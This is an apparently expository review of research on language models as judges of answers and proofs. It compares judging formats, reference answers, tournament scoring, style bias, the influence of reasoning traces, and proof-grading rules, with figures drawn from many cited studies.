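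It is also cheap, because the same answer can be used to judge many responses. On a test with sixteen responses to each question, one GPT-5.6 answer and sixteen calls to the decision model Jev cost about half a cent per question, while having GPT-5.6 reason about every response cost more than 8 cents.

### How good does the judge's own answer have to be?

GPT-4o's κ rose by 0.08 when it used its own answer and that answer was right, and fell by 0.14 when the answer was wrong. If these effects are typical, GPT-4o would need to answer more than about 64% of questions correctly for using its own answers to raise κ overall. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives about 36%.

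*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a threshold between those figures. Its eleven judges marked one response at a time as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, judges did better with their own answer as a reference if they could answer more than 50% of the questions correctly. The researchers warn that the threshold will vary between datasets. A judge whose reference answer is wrong may reject a correct response because it doesn't match.

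Lin and colleagues also question how closely judging depends on solving. Across whole datasets, models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' results. Within a dataset, however, a judge's ability to solve a particular question only weakly predicted whether it would judge a response to that question correctly. After adjusting for whether the response was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset.

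This is partly because the judges approved responses too readily, calling 11 to 22 percentage points more of them correct than really were. A judge with this habit will often accept correct responses to problems it can't solve and incorrect responses to problems it can. The habit has less effect in Krumdick and colleagues' pairs, where the judge must choose between a right and a wrong response, so being able to solve the problem matters more.

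Even a weak correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly can reflect a useful difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge solves 70% of questions and gives the right verdict on 80% of responses. A correlation of 0.25 would mean that its verdicts are about 22 percentage points more accurate on the questions it can solve than on those it can't. That difference is large enough to influence the choice of judge, but it doesn't make the verdict on any single question certain.

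Using the judge's own answer as a reference raised the average correlation by 0.35. Lin and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use this method can choose a judge by how well it answers similar questions. Existing tests can measure a model's ability to answer questions, so evaluators don't need to collect expert grades of other models' responses.

When a judge doesn't know whether it can solve a problem, it can try solving it several times before reading the responses. If four attempts give 3/10 and another four give 9/25, it should not use either answer as a reference. Consistent answers are more reassuring, but they can all come from the same mistake, so the judge still needs to check the disputed step and test the final answers.

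### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Finding two factors of a large number may take a long time, but multiplying them takes seconds. The advantage is less consistent when a model has to judge two written solutions. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and also judge the pairs of answers. Overall accuracy was similar on the two tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. In mathematics and coding, however, the two accuracies differed in opposite directions.

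| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(Tan and colleagues print Llama's 67.9% under reasoning, but it must belong to mathematics, since it equals 38 of 56 questions and no whole number of the 98 reasoning questions.)

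All four models were more accurate at judging answers than at solving problems in mathematics, but more accurate at solving than judging in coding. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a judge chooses between only two answers but has to choose correctly in both presentation orders. The samples are also small, with 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs. But these limitations apply to both fields, so they don't explain why the results go in opposite directions.

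A likely reason is that the mistake in a mathematical argument is often in a line that the judge can check, whereas a program may look right and fail only on unusual inputs. The judges in these tests read the programs without running them. An evaluator who can run code should look for an input on which the two programs give different outputs, then work out the correct output for that input. This is similar to finding the first step where two mathematical arguments differ. The input should be small enough to solve by hand, because models also make mistakes about expected outputs. When Jiang and colleagues asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect test case, the best judge was right only 79% of the time.

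*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides further evidence that checking mathematics is easier than writing it. Three models checked their own solutions to very hard problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison favours checking, however, because a model can label a step correctly by guessing, while writing a correct step requires it to produce the mathematics.

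Checking can also save money without improving accuracy. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared using GPT-4o to solve 181 mathematics problems with using it to check a much smaller model's solutions. Both methods solved the same share of problems, but GPT-4o used 193 tokens per prompt as a checker and 483 as a solver. The saving is only in GPT-4o's tokens, since the smaller model also had to generate its solutions.

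A cheap model may be good enough for some checking. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared how well models judged whether 200 proof attempts should pass or fail. GPT-OSS-120B did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and cost about a hundredth as much. But when the models ranked the proofs by quality, Opus's ranking was closer to the human scores.

Factual questions offer less to check. If one response says 1912 and the other 1913, there may be no calculation to inspect, and a judge without access to sources has to remember the date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers than at producing them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The paper suggests that this result reflects the particular facts tested, and that models can be better at checking than at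 answering in other cases. Looking up the fact is safer for an evaluator than relying on memory.

### Testing solutions the judge can't follow

A judge may be unable to solve a research mathematics problem or check the disputed step, but it can still test whether a solution's method works on related problems with known answers. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) score solutions this way in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*.

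They give a model the original problem and one proposed solution as an example, then ask it to solve closely related problems. A program checks its answers. The solution's score is the share of these attempts that are correct:

U = (correct attempts on related problems)/(all attempts on related problems).

The researchers repeat this for each proposed solution and prefer the one with the highest score. They expect a correct solution to contain a method that helps the model solve the related problems, and a wrong one to help less or cause errors.

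One of their examples asks for a count in an algebraic structure of type D₈. The right answer is 11,504. A wrong solution identifies the right objects to count but gives the number of a different kind of object, 170. A related problem asks for the same count in a structure of type E₇, and a model that copies the wrong solution's method would get it wrong for the same reason.

To test the score, mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems and 122 variants. For each original problem, the researchers collected four correct and five incorrect solutions written by models, and one written by an expert. GPT-OSS-120B's top choice was correct 67.2% of the time when it judged the solutions directly, and 76.3% of the time with the new score. The chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 71% to 80%. Both methods used 64 attempts per solution, so the improvement did not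 come simply from more computation.

The advantage was greatest on problems that the model could not solve. As problems became harder, the gap between scores for right and wrong solutions shrank sharply under direct judging but stayed large under the new method. The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rated above average as a direct judge but below average by the new method. In 71% of them, missing steps made the argument impossible to reconstruct. Direct judges had apparently accepted polished arguments that gave another solver little to use.

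This also means the method tests more than the final answer. Response A to the bag problem, a bare "3/10", shows no working that could help with a bag of four red balls and one blue. Although correct, it might therefore score no better than a wrong answer without working.

The new method can also fail when problems are easy. A capable model shown Response B's argument would probably ignore its mistake and solve the related bag problem correctly, so B would score well. On competition problems, which are much easier than the research problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when the model judged directly and 85.6% of the time with the new method. If the related problems are too hard, the model fails whichever solution it sees, so the score again doesn't help evaluators choose between the answers.

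Related problems can be expensive to obtain. The mathematicians received about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. To reduce the cost, Son and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write related problems and kept those on which three models gave the same answer. With these problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 72% of the time, compared with 45% when it judged directly. These percentages are less certain than the results on the expert-written problems because a model, not a mathematician, graded the solutions.

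## Judging the responses together or one at a time

An evaluator can ask for one pairwise comparison or a separate pointwise mark for each response, and the two formats lead to different mistakes.

### What speaks for each format

Reading two responses together makes a small difference easier to notice. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics contest. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20, counting rotations as different. Both responses work out that 7 must sit between 1 and 2, and that this leaves eight arrangements for any fixed position of the 7. One response stops at 8, while the other multiplies by the seven possible positions and gets the correct answer, 56. The first argument looks complete on its own, but the missing factor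 of 7 is hard to overlook when the two are read together.

A judge that compares two responses also doesn't have to decide what a score means. A pointwise judge must decide for itself what separates right from wrong, or a 7 from an 8, and may decide differently each time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a contrast between two responses to the same question isolates the feature that matters. Comparison may help weak judges most. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small models guessed almost at random when they assessed reasoning traces one at a time, but were more stable when they compared them.

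A pointwise judge marks each response separately, so it can reject both 9/25 and 1/10, while a pairwise judge restricted to A and B has to pick one. A pointwise judge also can't be swayed by the other response, because it never sees it. Scoring takes fewer judgements too when there are many responses. Comparing every pair among *N* responses takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 judgements, so ten responses need 45 comparisons but only ten scores.

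Some judges are far better in one format than the other. On the formal proofs in *FormalRewardBench* (2026), the model Gödel-Prover-SFT was right 36.4% of the time when it scored each proof and 0.8% when it compared them, because its choice in comparisons depended on which proof came first. RISE-Judge did better with comparisons (32.0%) than with scores (18.9%).

### A tournament of comparisons

In the experiments in *V1*, a model chooses among its own attempts, and one programming problem shows how scoring them separately can fail. Only four of the 16 attempts were right. Scoring them one at a time, the model gave 10 out of 10 to nine of the 12 wrong attempts and three of the right ones, and gave the remaining right one a 3. The attempt it selected worked on small inputs but was too slow on large ones. When the model compared attempts, it selected a correct program that used a faster method.

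In each comparison, the model reads two solutions and rates the correctness of each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. The first comparisons are meant to match every solution with at least two others. The solutions are then ranked by their results so far, and the remaining comparisons are between solutions that are close in the ranking, since a match with a predictable result adds little information.

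A clear win counts more than a narrow one. For ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the weight of a comparison is

w = max(|r₁ − r₂|/9, 0.1),

and a solution's overall score is its weighted win rate,

μ = (sum of weight × result)/(sum of weights),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. (The paper's text lists the codes for win and loss in reverse, but its algorithm gives a win 1.)

Suppose a solution beats one rival by 8 to 3 and loses to another by 5 to 6. The win has weight 5/9 and the loss has weight 1/9, so

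μ = (5/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0)/(5/9 + 1/9) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

An ordinary win rate would be 0.5. If the solution then tied with a third rival at 7 to 7, the tie would have the minimum weight of 0.1 and μ would fall slightly, to 0.79. The weighting assumes that the judge is more likely to be right when the gap between the scores is wide, so a confident mistake distorts μ more than a hesitant one.

With 16 attempts per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, was 73.3% with the tournament and 66.1% with separate scores. On HMMT, a mathematics contest, the tournament's gain was 10 percentage points, but this is probably only three problems, since one sitting has about 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose among eight proposed fixes for each of 300 real software issues. Its choices resolved 33.3% of the issues when it compared fixes and 28.3% when it scored them separately.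 Always taking the first fix resolved 26.3%.

The tournament uses up to three times as many judging calls as scoring, but the extra calls don't explain the whole advantage. With 64 calls in total, including those that generated the solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 45% on coding problems with comparisons and about 33% with scores.

Guan and Du also found an advantage in comparing solutions. Their judges each assess one aspect of a solution, such as its logic, and vote on which of two solutions advances in a knockout tournament. The method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. One of the methods it beat used the same aspects but had the judges approve or reject each solution separately.

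*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models on sets of ten responses. Judges usually selected better responses by comparing them than by scoring each one, partly because they scored too leniently, and some gave all ten responses the same high score. But even with comparisons, no judge reliably did better than taking the most common answer on two mathematics datasets. In coding, most judges selected worse programs than the one the model would have given by default. These judges are now old, but the most common answer is still an easy baseline to compute for anyone choosing among many attempts.

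### When scores tie

Scores can look sensible across a whole dataset and still be of little use for choosing between two responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena with four responses each, and had GPT-5 score every response from 0 to 100. The correlation between these scores and the dataset's reference scores was 0.47, which many evaluators would accept. Landesberg then measured how much would be gained by always choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest:

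share of possible gain = (quality of chosen response − quality of random choice)/(quality of best response − quality of random choice).

Choosing responses by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over choosing at random. For example, if four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and the best choice is 0.90. Achieving 21% of that gain would raise the average to about 0.78.

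The overall correlation was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between questions. Some questions get poor responses from every model, and a judge that scores those responses low will agree with the reference even if it can't identify the best response to each question. Among responses to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs were tied.

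Direct comparison recovered part of this loss. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 pairs with one deliberately bad response inflate both shares. The results are clearer on the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference preferred one response. The comparisons were 78.5% accurate on these pairs, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference between responses it had scored equally.

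Comparisons did worse than scores in a smaller test where the judge compared all six pairs among four responses. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2% with scores, while GPT-5 captured 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. But the test covered only 100 questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main test that the two figures can't be directly comparable.

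An evaluator who scores responses separately can reduce ties by scoring each response several times and averaging the results. On 500 of the questions, averaging five scores per response reduced ties for first place from 99% of questions to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Most of Landesberg's results concern general quality, not correctness. In a separate test on 512 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, choosing responses by score captured about 30% of the possible gain. Some ties are harmless on such problems, because two right answers should get the same score.

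### When style misleads the judge

Comparisons can also magnify differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of responses to MT-Bench questions, once by comparing them and once by scoring each from 1 to 7. Another model, told not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing response in a different style, and the judges assessed the pair again.

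| Change to the losing response | Preference flipped, comparisons | Preference flipped, scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were no more resistant. Averaged over the three styles, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters flipped its comparisons 38% of the time, compared with 33% for one with 3 billion.

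A low flip rate doesn't prove that scoring works, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment helps to rule this out by showing that scores responded to real faults. They wrote instructions with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs, so that a program could check which response was better. When a response that broke one or two rules was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

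The researchers also tested pairs in which both responses followed every rule and differed only in style. When the judges scored the responses one at a time, they gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs. When they compared the two responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties.

These results suggest that responses like B could mislead a judge. But the judges were small or older models, and they were checking formatting, not mathematics. A judge that solves the bag problem first has a reason to reject 9/25 regardless of how confident B sounds.

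### Why the studies disagree

The kind of pair affects which format works better, even with the same judge. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and on 319 trick pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. The table shows how often four of their judges agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Trick pairs, scores | Trick pairs, comparisons |
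|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Every judge did better comparing responses than scoring them one at a time on ordinary pairs, but worse on trick pairs. Ties may explain part of this reversal. The researchers used whole-number scores, which often tie, on the ordinary pairs and finer scores on the trick pairs. On trick pairs, the disadvantage of comparisons shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for current models.

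*V1* resembles the ordinary pairs in that all its solutions to a problem come from the same model. They therefore probably differ little in style, and comparing them can draw attention to differences in method. Tripathi and colleagues instead changed the style and kept the content the same. Even so, *V1* includes a case where appearances misled the judge, which chose an elaborate software fix that changed two files and introduced new errors over a shorter, correct one.

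The studies also treat forced choices differently. When two solutions are both right, a tournament succeeds by picking either one, but Tripathi and colleagues' equal-quality test counts either pick as an error. A judge that always names a winner can therefore do well in one study and badly in the other. In Landesberg's data, the reference scores tied in only 16% of pairs, so naming a winner usually made sense.

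It makes sense to combine the two formats, because an evaluator with two conflicting answers often doesn't know whether either is right or whether style is hiding a mistake. Jeong and colleagues had the judge assess each response alone, then gave it both assessments when it compared them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trick pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67% to 64%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either type.

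Assessing each response separately doesn't guarantee a sensible verdict. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts from ordinary comparisons and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the worse response's flaw but chosen that response anyway. The final instruction should therefore require the judge to base the verdict on the errors found.

### Which verdicts to allow

A judge that must name a winner will usually pick one even when it has little reason to prefer either response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the competing responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale under one judge and 0.36 under another. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the responses, and often changed their choice when asked again.

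Guan and Du allow a verdict of "no preference" because both solutions may be equally right or equally wrong. If the votes in their tournament are tied, they pick a winner at random. This is reasonable in a tournament, where one solution has to advance, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which answer is right.

A single "tie" option is also too vague, because it could mean that both responses are right, that both are wrong or that the judge can't tell. Five verdicts would be better: A, B, both, neither and undecided. Tripathi and colleagues' judges rarely declared a tie even when they could, so the evaluator should ask for a separate mark on each response and check that the verdict follows from the marks.

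| Marks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | The right response |
| Both right | Both, if the answers are equivalent or the problem allows more than one |
| Both wrong | Neither |
| One right, one uncertain | The right response, if the answers conflict and only one can be right; otherwise undecided |
| One wrong, one uncertain | Undecided |
| Both uncertain | Undecided |

If the judge marks two incompatible answers correct, it should check again. If it has refuted 9/25 but can't confirm 1/10, it should keep its verdict at "undecided" and change it to "neither" only if it also refutes 1/10.

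The prompts can follow this outline:

1. Give the judge only the problem. "Solve this problem. State your final answer, or say that you cannot determine it."
2. In a separate conversation for each response, give the judge the problem and that response. "Is the final answer right, wrong or uncertain? Use the working only as evidence about the answer. Ignore length, tone and missing working. Identify the first error, if there is one."
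3. Give the judge the problem, both responses and its earlier notes. "Find the first point where the responses disagree and check it. Change a mark only if you can state the reason. Return A, B, both, neither or undecided. Do not choose a wrong answer because the other is worse."

The second prompt borrows from *V1*'s instructions for mathematics, which tell the judge to grade only the final answer and use the reasoning only to assess whether that answer is trustworthy. Without such an instruction, a judge might mark down Response A for showing no working.

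This outline takes four calls for one pair, but the evaluator can reuse the results of the first three if the same responses appear in other pairs. If the verdict is "neither", an evaluator choosing an answer for a user can generate more attempts, and an evaluator training a model can withhold the reward from both responses. An "undecided" pair needs a stronger judge or a person with the relevant expertise.

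## Answers without justification and reasoning that does not support its answer

A right answer can come with a bad argument or with none at all. A judge comparing two responses therefore has three separate questions to answer about each:

1. Is the final answer right?
2. Does the reasoning in the response establish it?
3. Does the judge have good grounds for believing that it is right?

Response A gives only "3/10", which is correct, with no reasoning. A judge who counts the ten pairs of balls has good grounds for accepting it, but those grounds come from the judge's own work. A judge who couldn't solve the problem would have no such grounds and should mark A "uncertain" even though it is right.

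The verdict also depends on what the task asks for.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Verdict if the task asks for an answer | Verdict if the task asks for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Right | Pass |
| Right | Flawed | Right | Fail, unless the flaw is minor |
| Right | Absent | Right | Fail |
| Wrong | Sound until a slip in stating the answer | Wrong | Usually fail, but a grader may forgive an obvious copying slip |
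| Wrong | Flawed or absent | Wrong | Fail |

The bag problem asks only for a probability, so A beats B's 9/25, even though only B gives an argument. If the problem asked for a proof, the verdict would be "neither", because A has no proof and B's argument fits a different problem, in which the first ball is put back. The evaluator could still record separately that A's answer is right.

Some grading prompts include an explicit rule for answers given without reasoning. Under the prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), the grader checks only whether the final answer is correct, and the response doesn't need to include reasoning or calculations.

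Reasoning can also support an answer without showing that it is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prompts a judge to assess whether the reasoning would lead to the stated answer, even if that answer is wrong. Response B would get the top label because 3/5 × 3/5 equals 9/25. *Beg to Differ* (2025) sorts responses into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning trace supports it. Response B belongs in the group with wrong answers and supporting reasoning. Such responses can be hard to reject because they are internally consistent, so the judge has to compare the argument with the problem.

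### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Flawed reasoning behind right answers is common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the right answers came with reasoning that scored below the study's threshold. The average share was highest, at 68%, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

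*GRACE* (2026) looked at traces in which at least one step was unfaithful to the text the model had to reason from, and found that 49.5% of them still reached the right answer. In some cases the model relied on a remembered fact that happened to agree with the text. In others it made a mistake and then corrected it.

Many errors in traces that reach the right answer don't affect the argument for it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* classified the errors in 24 such traces. Eight were in a line of thought the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of these, the model correctly predicted that a mute on a violin's bridge would lower a certain quantity, but gave the wrong reason. A reference answer doesn't help a judge find these errors,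 because the final answer matches it.

Reported rates of flawed reasoning depend heavily on whether researchers count every slip or only those that break the argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took contest solutions with correct final answers and had experts check whether the proofs were valid. Proofs with small, easily fixed mistakes still counted as valid. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer about equally often, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

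These differences affect how much a flaw should count against an answer. Suppose a judge initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, and every wrong answer comes with an invalid argument. If 30% of the model's right answers also come with one, finding an invalid argument lowers the chance that the answer is right to 0.3/(0.3 + 1) = 23%. If only 8% of them do, the chance falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 1) = 7%. An invalid argument is good evidence against an answer but doesn't prove it wrong, so the judge still needs to test the answer itself.

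### Does seeing the trace help the judge?

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether judges do better when they can read the trace behind an answer. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Ten models judged each answer with and without its trace. Without reasoning first, the judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

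The table shows results for Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, only 23.2% of which were correct. Each cell gives the figure without the trace first, then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% |
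| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |

As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all answers when it did not see the reasoning trace and 88.0% when it did. In 34% of cases, the trace led it to accept a wrong answer that it had rejected without it. One question was about the identity of the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The trace had the song on the wrong album, followed by a coherent account that led to the wrong name.

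Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that kind of mistake in only 0.6% of cases, and its overall accuracy rose by 8 points. But it also rejected 44% of right answers after reading the traces, compared with 9% before. This lowered its accuracy only a little because right answers were rare. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%.

A discriminative pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. If right and wrong answers had counted equally, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek's would have risen from 73% to 76%. The judges marked each answer separately, so these figures don't show how often either would pick the right response in a direct comparison. Some of Claude's caution may also have been reasonable, because "uncertain" covered both answers it judged wrong and answers it couldn't confirm.

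The other datasets gave mixed results. On HotpotQA, the traces lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59.2% to 44.6% and hardly changed GPT-4o's. On GSM8K, they raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94.0% of the answers were right and the judge accepted 99.0% of them. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH-500, which is a fairer test, the traces lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%, although a small Llama model improved.

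Traces from a stronger model misled even the strong judges. All six judges tested became less accurate at grading DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to Natural Questions after reading its traces. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them. Judges that reason before giving a verdict might be misled less often, but Tu and colleagues didn't test this.

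The models' own traces had a similar effect. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them in a separate step with the traces visible. Without the traces it accepted 53.7%.

### Irrelevant and false statements in the trace

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues altered the traces but not the answers. They first added four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, which broke the flow of the trace without adding errors. They then made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows how many answers the judges accepted on a different sample from Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of the answers were right.

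| Judge | Original trace | True statements at the end | True statements at the start | Same, with one made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 39.2% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The additions did not affect whether the answers were right, so ideally they would not have changed the verdicts. Yet the true statements alone cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 30 points when they came at the start. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost none of the answers, although nearly half were right. Additions at the end usually did less harm, perhaps because the judge had already read a coherent argument.

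Making one statement false usually lowered acceptance a little further, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect. The judges therefore reacted more to the broken flow than to the false facts. The experiment didn't test false statements about the question itself, which might have mattered more.

### What graders require of a proof

When a task asks for a proof, graders need rules for how much detail is enough. Dekoninck and colleagues developed such rules for 13 experts who graded 5,062 proofs written by language models. The experts had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. A proof passed if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points available in such a competition.

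A proof could therefore pass even if it:

- contained a small calculation mistake that was easy to fix
- missed a special case that was easy to settle
- skipped a step that followed with little work.

It failed if it:

- called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious
- left out lengthy algebra, even if it described the method
- extended a pattern to all cases without proving that it holds
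- relied on a theorem that the grader couldn't easily find online.

In a proof for the bag problem, a model could skip reducing 6/20 to 3/10, but it would have to explain why the second draw has probability 2/4.

The instructions told the models not to skip steps, so graders assumed that a model calling a step "trivial" didn't know how to derive it. The models rarely admitted that they were stuck, doing so only 114 times in more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those admissions came from o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same olympiad geometry problem in over 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, when it seemed to have run out of ideas.

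With these rules, two experts grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts.

### Where proof graders go wrong

Scoring accurately on a fine scale is harder than marking pass or fail. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, then used the scores to develop a model judge called ProofGrader. It gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median of five scores. Its scores differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

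The reference solution and marking scheme account for most of that accuracy. A single o3 score was off by 1.68 points without them and by 0.96 with them, so repeating the grading added little. They helped particularly with bad proofs: without them, o3 scored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. One marking scheme gives no credit for merely stating theorems or working through specific examples, which prevents a judge from rewarding work that doesn't advance the proof.

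ProofGrader still made serious mistakes. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions that it had scored very differently from the experts. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false, and it treated some fatal errors as small gaps. It also marked down correct proofs for early missteps that didn't affect the final argument, counted a single flaw twice and required justification for tiny steps. In a side-by-side comparison, these errors can combine to put a polished false proof ahead of a correct one with a clumsy start.

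Newer models still fell short of experts on a demanding test. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, produced 48 solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts scored each one from 0 to 7.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Giving 7 to a proof that deserves 1 therefore counts 36 times as much as a one-point error. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.76. None of the 14 models reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without these materials, the best model reached 0.53.

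The extra materials didn't help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less with the experts when given the materials, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and invented claims instead. A different grading method helped some of the larger models. Ospanov and colleagues had the model write a case for each possible grade, then repeatedly assess which case was fairest. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.63 with this method, up from 0.46 with a majority vote using ProofGrader's prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement was 0.66 with either method.

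These results are hard to compare with GPT-5's much better 89.3% on the Open Proof Corpus, because Ospanov and colleagues asked for exact scores and planted errors in otherwise expert solutions. They also tested only six problems, so the precise figures may not carry over to other proofs.

Human writing can also be harder for models to grade. In Mao, Xu and colleagues' *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 28.7% of high-school students' exam answers, compared with 12.8% of model-written solutions to the same problems. Two human graders never differed by that much on a sample of 50 student answers. Of Gemini's 64 large errors, 26 involved misjudging how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Another 20 involved being too lenient about logical gaps, and the remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

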